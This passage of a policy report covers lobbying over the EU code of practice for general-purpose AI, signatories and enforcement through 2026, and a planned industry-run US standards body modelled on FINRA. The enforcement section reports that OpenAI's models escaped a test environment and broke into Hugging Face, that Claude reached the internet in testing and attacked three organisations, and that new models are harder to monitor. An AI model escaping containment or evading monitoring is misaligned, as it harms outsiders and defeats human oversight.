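Industry's clearest gain was weaker publication requirements. After developers objected that publishing their frameworks and model reports was burdensome and went beyond the Act, the experts allowed more redactions in the second draft but kept the requirement to publish. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess and reduce risks. The final code keeps that condition and requires only summaries.

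The experts acknowledged in the third draft that publishing such documents was "already a common practice in the industry". The old requirement would therefore have placed little extra burden on leading developers, but would have stopped them from abandoning the practice later. CDT complained that the change made secrecy the default. BSA, by contrast, listed better protection of trade secrets among the final code's improvements.

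### Copyright divided the associations

The duty to check data from third parties weakened at every stage. In the second draft, a developer that acquired a private dataset had to seek assurances that the supplier had respected copyright. If the assurances were insufficient, or the dataset was public, the developer had to examine random samples. In the third draft, the developer only had to try to find out whether the supplier's software had obeyed robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated crawlers what they may copy. The final code has no such measure. Bitkom welcomed this as an increase in legal certainty.

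The rule on infringing output became firmer. The third draft set a standard of "reasonable efforts" to stop a model from memorising works so thoroughly that it repeatedly produced infringing copies. The association eco wanted the rule removed, arguing that the Act contained no such duty and that infringing copies usually arise in finished products rather than in the underlying model. The final code requires appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent infringing output.

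These opposite changes help explain why two associations reacted so differently on the day of publication. Bitkom found the code simpler and closer to the Act, though it had reservations about the search for risks and the paperwork for copyright complaints. CCIA Europe said the copyright section had "worsened", listing new measures on complaints, search engines and future ways for copyright holders to opt out.

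None of the three subjects was new. The second and third drafts already included a complaints procedure, encouraged search companies not to make a website harder to find because its owner had opted out of AI training, and promoted work on new opt-out standards. CCIA may have meant that these measures were new compared with the Act, or that the final wording was stricter. Still, a researcher who relied on its press statement would overestimate how much industry lost in the last round.

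### Smaller companies

The associations' demands on relief for smaller companies conflicted. The second draft exempted small and medium-sized companies from several copyright requirements, including the duty to let copyright holders submit complaints. CCIA Europe, whose best-known members are very large, claimed that legislators had rejected treating companies differently by size. Legislators may have rejected separate sets of duties, but the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

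The third draft extended the complaints procedure to companies of every size and contained far fewer exemptions. Much of this change had a technical cause and may not reflect CCIA's influence. Most of the copyright exemptions were attached to performance indicators, and the experts removed all the indicators from the code. They explained that several of the indicators for testing models were too easy to meet without achieving their purpose.

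eco, which has many smaller members, wanted requirements that small companies could meet more easily. It objected, for instance, to the third draft's use of doctorates as a qualification for people who test models. No single score can describe the associations' success on this row, because a gain for one could be a loss for another. This is also a reason to doubt joint statements that claim to represent companies of all sizes. The May statement, which both CCIA Europe and Allied for Startups signed, did not mention relief for small developers at all.

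### Separating associations from companies

Associations and companies asked for much the same things on the main disputes, so comparing the drafts does not show whose requests mattered. The experts' notes help somewhat. When the experts identify the source of a request, they usually refer to "providers", meaning developers, or to stakeholders in general. However, developers and their associations may have repeated each other's arguments.

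A few smaller requests appear in an association's paper but not in the one that probably came from Microsoft. The European Tech Alliance did not want the code to require participation in standard-setting organisations. The second draft had only encouraged companies to support work on standards, but one of its indicators was a record of the meetings they had attended. The next draft, published two weeks after the Alliance's paper, dropped that indicator. However, it dropped all the other indicators too, and the experts had originally planned to publish it ten days before the Alliance's paper appeared.

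eco also objected to keeping documentation about a model for ten years after its withdrawal from the market. In the final code, the ten years begin when the developer first places the model on the market, which can shorten the period considerably. The probable Microsoft paper did not raise this point, so it is a better candidate for an association's influence. But the AI Act already uses the same ten-year period for the representatives that foreign developers must appoint in the EU. The experts could have made the change simply to match the law.

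Fine-tuning is the most promising case because the associations' members had their own interest in it. A bank or car maker that adapts a model could become legally responsible for it as a developer. eco and the national digital associations asked for clearer limits, while the paper probably written by Microsoft did not mention the issue. In guidelines published later in July 2025, the Commission said that a company would normally become responsible only if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few companies that adapt large models use nearly that much.

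This result was outside the code, but it probably mattered more to most of the associations' members than anything in it. Associations can be expected to be persuasive on such a request, because it affects many companies that have no regular contact with the AI Office. However, they were not alone in making it. The unsigned paper on the second draft in Germany's lobby register, which a company may have written, had made a similar case for car makers, banks and insurers. The experts had also called for narrow duties for such companies since the second draft.

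Some requests that came mainly from associations failed. For example, eco wanted to delete the passage about search engines. The paper that probably came from Microsoft proposed no change to that passage, even though Microsoft runs a search engine. The passage remained, and CCIA Europe was still complaining about it in July.

### Other explanations for the changes

The American government's letter about the code came too late to affect the third draft, but it could have influenced the later removal of the duty on third-party data. Associations, developers and Ebers had all criticised the copyright measures by then, so the letter was at most one influence among several.

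The limits of the Act explain more of the changes. The experts cited those limits as their reason for weakening the publication requirement. The limits could also explain why the experts removed the duty on third-party data, which Ebers had described as an addition to the law. But he had made the same objection to external evaluation and to the rule on infringing output, and both remained. The legal argument seems to have worked best when the experts did not consider a measure essential, or when few influential people defended it.

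The experts' own judgment is harder to test as an explanation because it could account for almost any change. The notes show the experts refusing requests and making technical improvements that nobody is known to have lobbied for. The notes also show how often developers' objections led to new wording, though a good technical objection should change the wording whoever makes it.

The third draft also gave industry bodies a possible role that none of the associations had requested in their papers. It required developers to use "state-of-the-art" methods, and a method could qualify through "relevant industry consensus". Technical reports from a body like the Frontier Model Forum could then have served as evidence of what the code required. The AI Office kept some control because it could list model-testing methods it considered insufficient. The draft also suggested that industry groups could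 help developers pool their forecasts of dangerous capabilities and share the work of testing models.

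## Signing, refusing and enforcing the EU code, July 2025 to December 2026

Developers had about three weeks to decide whether to sign the final code before their duties under the AI Act began. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and asked existing developers to sign before 1 August. A day after publication, Google, Meta and OpenAI were undecided, according to Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Euronews reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

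### What a signature changes

A company that signs the code can use it to explain how it complies with the AI Act, and the AI Office then concentrates on whether the company keeps to the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing does not prove that the company complies with the Act. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties of all developers, and the safety and security chapter covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A company that leaves out a chapter has to show in another way that it meets the duties that chapter covers.

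A company that signs no part of the code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

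Suppose a developer wants to test a new model only with its own staff. If it has signed the code's safety chapter, it has to appoint outside evaluators or show that an exemption applies. If it has not signed, it can argue that its internal tests are just as good, but it has to describe them, compare them with outside evaluation and persuade the AI Office. A company that refuses to sign has more freedom over its methods, but officials will still compare them with the code.

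CCIA Europe's complaint that signatories are worse off than non-signatories is therefore only partly right. Where the code goes further than the Act, a non-signatory may be able to comply by doing less. But it has to prove that its measures are enough, and the AI Office may disagree.

Signing could also reduce a fine, though the Act sets no fixed discount for companies that follow the code. Fines are capped at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Even a small reduction would be valuable, but the company cannot calculate it in advance, and the Commission has not yet fined any model developer under the Act.

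The Commission's AI Office said it would not necessarily treat a new signatory as having broken the code if the company needed time to carry out every measure, for example on cybersecurity. This met part of BSA's request for more time without changing any deadline.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, as Twitter did from the disinformation code, but they must still meet their duties under the Act. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated text. Companies can therefore refuse to sign each new version, and their associations can again warn that members might refuse.

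### Who signed

The European Commission's latest list has 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The table also includes two large companies that did not sign.

| Companies | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | Signed | Signed | Optional unless they develop or plan a model with systemic risk |
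| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Apple, Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued, much as CCIA Europe had, that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright rules excessive. It must now show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list of signatories either.

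*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a compliance newsletter, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, the same total as in an earlier version of the European Commission's list. Eight of those names have since disappeared from the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. Only AI Studio Delta has joined, which leaves 22. Gardhouse and colleagues may have counted 24 because they checked the list on a different date.

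The Commission has not explained these changes to its list. Companies that only plan to develop a general-purpose model can sign, so some of the eight may never have had a model the code covered. Others may have withdrawn. The number of signatories fell by about a quarter, but no leading developer left, so the loss probably matters little for safety.

### Whether association opposition reduced uptake

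If CCIA Europe's criticism had discouraged companies from signing, its members should have signed less often than other developers. Of the four members Stieffatre names, Amazon and Google signed, while Apple and Meta did not. Of the two BSA members named, Microsoft signed and Adobe did not. Three of these six companies therefore signed a code that their association had criticised.

Apple and Adobe are less relevant than the other four because they are not among the main developers of the most capable models. A fairer comparison uses eight leading developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Two of the three that Stieffatre lists as CCIA members signed every chapter (67%), compared with four of the other five (80%). If Meta had signed, the CCIA members would have had the higher rate.

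Most of the other critical associations are no better as a test, because few of their members develop general-purpose models. Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which says it does not lobby, signed the code, and Meta again did not.

Industry associations' pressure for a less demanding code may have increased the number of signatories, if the lighter final text persuaded Google to sign.

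Legal certainty is a more convincing explanation for many of the signatures. A company that signs the safety chapter has a clearer idea of what the AI Office expects. This could also explain why xAI signed that chapter and rejected the one on copyright. Safety commitments mainly concern the regulator, while authors and publishers might try to use a company's copyright commitments against it in a lawsuit.

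Customers may have mattered more for companies such as IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow and WRITER, which sell AI mainly to other businesses. Business customers need to know what they are buying and whether a regulator might object to it, and a signature gives the sales team a simple answer. But Adobe also sells to businesses and is not on the list of signatories, so customer demand cannot have been decisive for every company.

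The start of the legal duties in August 2025 seems to have led more companies to sign than the prospect of fines a year later. Almost every company on the latest list had signed by February 2026, and approaching enforcement does not seem to have persuaded Meta or Apple. They may consider their own methods of compliance adequate, or expect the Commission to be reluctant to punish a large American company.

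### Running the code after signature

The AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026 and chairs it. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes its purpose as helping companies prepare for enforcement. The taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July, two weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that participants at the July meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, a serious gap in some developers' plans for managing risk. If competitors have begun to release unsafe models, such a clause allows a developer to consider releasing a model it would otherwise hold back. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little risk when people can already use one.

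Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers both set their limit for a certain risk at 10. The first misjudges a new model and releases it at 14. The second then uses its clause to release a model at 14 and, because one more point seems small, adds a feature that raises the risk to 15. The first can now cite the second and go to 16. Each step adds little, but both companies end up far above the limit they chose.

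The AI Office told the taskforce that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures. That is stricter than letting each company decide for itself, but "exceptional" still needs a definition. A developer under commercial pressure will believe more readily than an outsider that its rival's model is unsafe.

The AI Office also explained at the meeting that studying how people use a model can form part of the monitoring that the code requires after release. It discussed a copyright measure under which signatories publish information about their web crawlers and automatically notify affected copyright holders of updates.

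In October 2026 the Commission published a much longer interpretation of one part of the code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It deals with Commitment 8, which requires a developer to decide who is responsible for systemic risk inside the company. The code names four responsibilities:

- Risk oversight means supervising how the company manages risk, for example through a committee of the board.
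- Risk ownership means managing the risk directly, which could fall to the head of the team building the model.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking their work, a typical job for a chief risk officer.
- Risk assurance means giving the board an independent view of whether the system works, as an internal auditor might.

The report interprets these provisions based on their wording, their purpose and related law, then compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommendations and a checklist for allocating the four responsibilities. The code also requires developers to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". A regulator would struggle to prove that a company's culture was unhealthy but can easily show that nobody held one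 of the four roles, so the checklist could make this commitment easier to enforce without changing the code's text.

Associations have no obvious role in this work. Only companies that develop general-purpose models, or may do so in future, can sign the code, so an association cannot join the taskforce as a signatory. It can still help members prepare their arguments, as it could during the drafting. But associations focused their public efforts on the code's wording, and companies now discuss its meaning directly with the AI Office.

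The AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, is open to wider interests. Its members elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had criticised the third draft, represents non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes, who represents commercial members, comes from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, rather than from an industry association. The AI Office asked the forum about AI companions and agents, not about the code.

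Some signatories have explained their compliance in public. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Outsiders can learn from such an account what a company believes it is doing, but they cannot use it to check whether the company has left anything out.

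Disclosure about training data has been worse. Many developers published only brief summaries of the data they used, or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Act itself requires these summaries, so refusing to sign the code does not exempt a company.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, despite industry's calls for more time and simpler rules. The July 2026 amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, mainly delayed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028. The amendment affected the code mainly through a new procedure for assessing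 codes.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out the sequence of the Commission's new powers. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91, then evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to correct a problem or take the model off the market. It can impose fines under Article 101. For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than a fine, since the loss would continue until the company solved the problem.

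The AI Office also opened three channels for outside information. Anyone can file a complaint, employees and others who work with a developer can report breaches confidentially, and companies that build on a model can report that its developer has not met its duties. The last channel could interest industry associations, because many of their members build on these models. An association that asked for light rules during the drafting might now have members who want the AI Office to enforce those rules.

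On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's supervision had been very cooperative until then.

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against model theft, monitoring after release, and how developers used outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how much access developers gave to external evaluators. Associations had tried and failed to make external evaluation voluntary, and it became one of the first subjects of enforcement.

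Separately, officials asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. These developers had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Euractiv did not name them. Only 21 companies on the latest list have signed the copyright chapter, so the rules also apply to companies that have not signed it, including at least ten of those contacted.

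Virkkunen said that some developers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This fits the promise that cooperative companies would face fewer questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond, without first proving that it breached the safety rules.

The most important test of the code involves two of its signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both had signed the whole code, including the chapter on managing such risks.

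The first incident also raised doubts about how and when the Commission learns of problems. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post or did not reach Parliament.

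In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies, and that the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

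Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing how far the Act reached when the inquiry became public. The companies can argue that the Act did not apply, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

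The Commission has a good argument, because a duty to assess a model's risks would be much less useful if it began only at release, especially when a model can harm outsiders before then. But a court may give more weight to the wording of the exemption. If the companies won, the Commission would find it much harder to enforce their commitments in the code to manage risks before release, since it can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

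An investigation could take years. The Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine under the draft rules of procedure it published in October 2026, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If the period began in July 2026, a qualifying step in July 2029 would move its end from July 2031 to July 2034, and later steps could extend it to July 2036 at most.

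*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted complaints in October that the Commission has too few staff and is moving too slowly. In November three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code fully. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The chemical industry's early code had the same weakness, but no public authority could inspect a company for breaking it. The AI Office has the power to inspect developers, but it needs engineers to do so.

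### The 2026 code on marking AI-generated content

A second code under the AI Act attracted far more signatories. It helps companies meet the Act's rules on marking AI-generated content. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content*. In the first section, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video promise to mark the output so that software can detect it. In the second, deployers, the organisations that use such systems, promise to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

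Associations had a more formal role this time. According to the European Commission, the drafting group included associations of deployers alongside AI companies, civil society groups and academics. Independent chairs led two working groups, one for each section. All participants could attend the technical workshops, whereas the code for general-purpose models had separate workshops for developers. An association representing publishers or advertisers could therefore hear a developer's technical argument and respond to it.

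Developers still had knowledge that the drafters needed. One way to mark text is to adjust a model's choice of words slightly, creating a statistical pattern that a detector can find. Very short texts contain too few words for this to work without reducing their quality. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the experts had discussed the minimum length with major developers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will mark their text with this kind of pattern.

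By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The signatories include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Some organisations appear in the total several times. Local offices of two advertising agencies, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 signatures.

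The rules cover many more organisations than those for general-purpose models, which explains much of the difference in numbers. Signatories can also rely on the code throughout the EU, while a company that doesn't sign may have to justify its methods to several of the national authorities that enforce most of these rules. Signatories must accept every commitment in a section they sign, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. That prevents the selective signing that weakened the disinformation code.

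Six of the eight leading developers signed the marking code's section for providers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The same number had signed every chapter of the code for general-purpose models, but that group included Amazon instead of Meta. xAI did not sign any part of the marking code.

Four members of CCIA Europe made different choices, which provides another test of the association's influence. Google signed both codes, Apple signed neither, Amazon signed only the code for general-purpose models, and Meta signed only the one on marking content. These differences suggest that each company judged the codes by the burden they would place on it. Meta, for example, could promise to mark AI-generated images without accepting the copyright commitments or outside testing in the other code.

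Two industry associations, the Hungarian digital association IVSZ and the Belgian construction association Embuild, signed the marking code. They signed as deployers, so they promised to label AI-generated content they publish. Their members can still decide for themselves, as advertising associations' members could when those associations signed the first disinformation code.

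## The plan for an industry-run standards body in the United States, 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so no AI regulator backed the pledges that developers made to the White House. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up, would also start without a regulator's backing. FINRA, the brokers' regulator that served as its model, gets most of its power from a federal law.

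### How FINRA regulates brokers

Self-regulation by American brokers was optional at first. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that could write and enforce rules for their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. The law let NASD members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, which made it expensive to stay out. From the 1960s the SEC supervised non-members directly, so a broker could choose between the association and the government. An AI developer in the EU has a similar choice, since it can sign the code or satisfy the AI Office in another way.

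Since 1983, Congress has required nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to an industry association. That association, NASD, became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

Compulsory membership makes expulsion a serious threat. Suppose a broker earns 50 million dollars a year from public customers and following the rules costs it 5 million. If membership were optional and worth only 3 million a year in reputation, the broker would save money by leaving. Under the present law, leaving would cost it all 50 million, so it stays. The American chemical association also had a policy of expelling persistent offenders, but an expelled company could have gone on selling chemicals.

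FINRA writes its own rules but must file every change with the SEC, which publishes the proposal, takes comments, and then approves or rejects it. Some changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC supervises most closely the changes that are most likely to be disputed. Its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists ten filings on which it acted between 15 October and 23 November 2026. Six took effect immediately, and most of these were technical, such as changes for overnight trading. The SEC approved two others, opened proceedings on a change to arbitration, and invited comments on the tenth.

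FINRA also examines firms' records and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA keeps the money from fines, and FINRA (2026) reported in March that its board had approved how to use the previous year's fine money. Keeping fines could tempt a regulator to fine firms for revenue, which is one reason to have someone outside the organisation review its penalties.

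FINRA can have authority over people who never registered with it. Eric Smith founded and mostly owned a brokerage but never registered with FINRA himself. He argued that it therefore had no power over him, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in June 2026 (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026).

Critics disagree about whether FINRA is too close to the industry or too much like a government. *FINRA Governance Review*, by Stoltmann and Edwards, argues that the industry has substantial control over FINRA even though public members hold a majority on its board. Stoltmann was president of an association of lawyers who represent investors. *Reforming FINRA* (Burton, 2017), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called FINRA neither a true self-regulatory organisation nor a government agency, and said it lacked the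 due process and transparency people normally expect from a regulator. Both criticisms can be right, since an organisation can have a government's power over small firms while large firms influence how it uses that power.

### FINRA's request for an industry majority

The public majority on FINRA's board grew out of a scandal at NASD, which in the early 1990s owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers in many large stocks avoided odd eighths, so the gap between their buying and selling prices was rarely less than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250 when the gap was 25 cents, compared with $125 when it was 12.5 cents.

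In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had not adequately investigated or enforced some of its rules and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC's order imposed 14 undertakings on NASD. One required substantial representation of the public and of people from outside the industry, and another protected an independent internal audit.

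On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members on its board. The SEC published the proposed by-law changes on 10 November, with comments due by 4 December. The table shows the present board, as listed by FINRA, and the smallest and largest boards the proposal would allow, calculated from the limits reported by Bureaucracy Times.

| | Present board | Smallest proposed board | Largest proposed board |
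|---|---|---|---|
| Public members | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Industry members | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 13 | 20 |
| Public share, without the chief executive | 54.5% | 41.7% | 47.4% |

The public members would lose their power to block a proposal that every industry member supports. If they vote together today, they win 12 to 11 even when the chief executive sides with the industry. On the smallest proposed board, the industry would win 7 to 6 even if the chief executive sided with the public members. On the largest, the same vote would be tied at 10. Board members often don't vote in blocs, however.

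The industry could also hold majorities on the nominating, finance and regulatory policy committees, and members could serve nine consecutive years instead of six. The nominating committee is especially important because it chooses candidates for the board. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), firms currently elect seven of the ten industry members by size category, with three seats each for small and large firms and one for mid-size firms. The board appoints the other board members, including all the public members, from the committee's candidates.

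FINRA argues that industry members bring expertise and that a smaller board would be more efficient. It also points out that NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict behind the 1996 order, but FINRA still regulates the firms whose representatives would control its board. Its other safeguards are more relevant: professional staff decide on enforcement, the audit committee would keep its public majority, and the SEC would still supervise the whole organisation.

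To make the change, FINRA needs the SEC's approval for the new by-laws and must apply separately for relief from the 1996 undertaking. A private standards body for AI could rewrite its board's rules whenever its founders agreed.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis published a proposal for an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Independent technical experts would review the most powerful models and develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would become a condition of releasing a model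 in the United States once the process had proved effective.

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). No existing association of AI developers had such a task. It would also have been the hardest of the body's tasks to carry out without a government, because each company would fear that another might not slow down.

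The administration was already considering something similar. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The developers had reasons to like the idea. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two best models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these measures excessive. With a standing body that published its tests, they would at least have known in advance what the government wanted.

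This makes the companies' support for regulation easier to understand. In the earlier example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, a credible threat of legislation persuaded a reluctant company to accept a code. Here the alternative was a series of sudden, unpredictable orders, and a company might prefer even quite strict rules to those. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised Hassabis's proposal, although they were competitors.

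Other technology executives did not want a new regulator. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's summary of The Information's account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. These explanations could both be true, since the executives' opposition could have strengthened officials who already disliked the plan. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

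The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took any further part. The companies had first asked for a body with government oversight, so the lack of it was not simply their choice. Without that oversight, they were free to decide the terms themselves.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together. Nine days later, The Information reported the Authority's name and details, and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which added to the urgency.

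### What the Standards Authority would do

The reported plan gives the Authority four main tasks:

- support testing by third parties before a company deploys a model
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into working standards
- set qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories.

The third task could fill the largest gap in the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own threshold for an intolerable risk. If the Authority set a common threshold, a model that one member had to withhold would also be unacceptable at the others. But the Authority could instead choose practices that all the founders already follow, and its "working standards" would then be no stricter than current practice. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance mostly describes what its members do, and three of the Forum's four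 founders are behind the new plan.

Qualified auditors would also be useful in the EU, where the code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. A recognised qualification would make that excuse harder to use. The incident rules would go beyond the Forum's information-sharing agreement if they made reporting compulsory. They would help more if reports went to a regulator with the power to act on them, and not only to competitors, which might take no action.

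The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already does some of this work. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted to supplement its tests with others. If the two bodies tested for the same danger and got different results, a developer could publicise the more favourable one, so the two bodies would need to agree in advance on which result counted.

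Membership was also unsettled. The Authority would decide which models were advanced enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of openly released models were not expected to be in the first group, but they could fall under the standards later if their models crossed the threshold. However, a private body would have no obvious way to impose its standards on a company that had not joined, and Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers had not been set out.

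The candidates for the body's leadership suggest that the founders wanted political support and technical credibility. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to the Trump White House, Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Two researchers, Beth Barnes of the evaluation group METR and Paul Christiano, were possible scientific advisers. Christiano had ties to the federal testers, as an adviser to CAISI, and to one of the companies under test, as a board member of OpenAI's foundation. According to 李, the group had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

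The next table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and the plan that the three companies were reportedly pursuing in September.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Reported plan for the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | SEC supervises it | Federal oversight | None at the start |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that serve the public | Voluntary, later a condition of release | Undecided |
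| Rules | SEC reviews every change | Tests developed with government agencies | Authority sets its own standards |
| Checks | Examines firms' records and conduct | Tests models up to 30 days before release | Supports outside tests; may run its own |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No release in the US, once participation is compulsory | Not set out |
| Leadership | Public majority, which FINRA wants to end | Independent technical experts | Candidates under discussion |

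The Authority would resemble FINRA mainly in its purpose and its origin in the industry. Legally, it would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum, but with auditors and more detailed standards. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of adding another organisation, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new institutions.

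The founders have not explained how they would divide the work with the Forum. One sensible arrangement would keep research and confidential warnings in the Forum, since both require engineers to speak freely, and give the Authority the standards and audits. Members might send fewer warnings if the Authority could use them to discipline members.

### Speed and expertise

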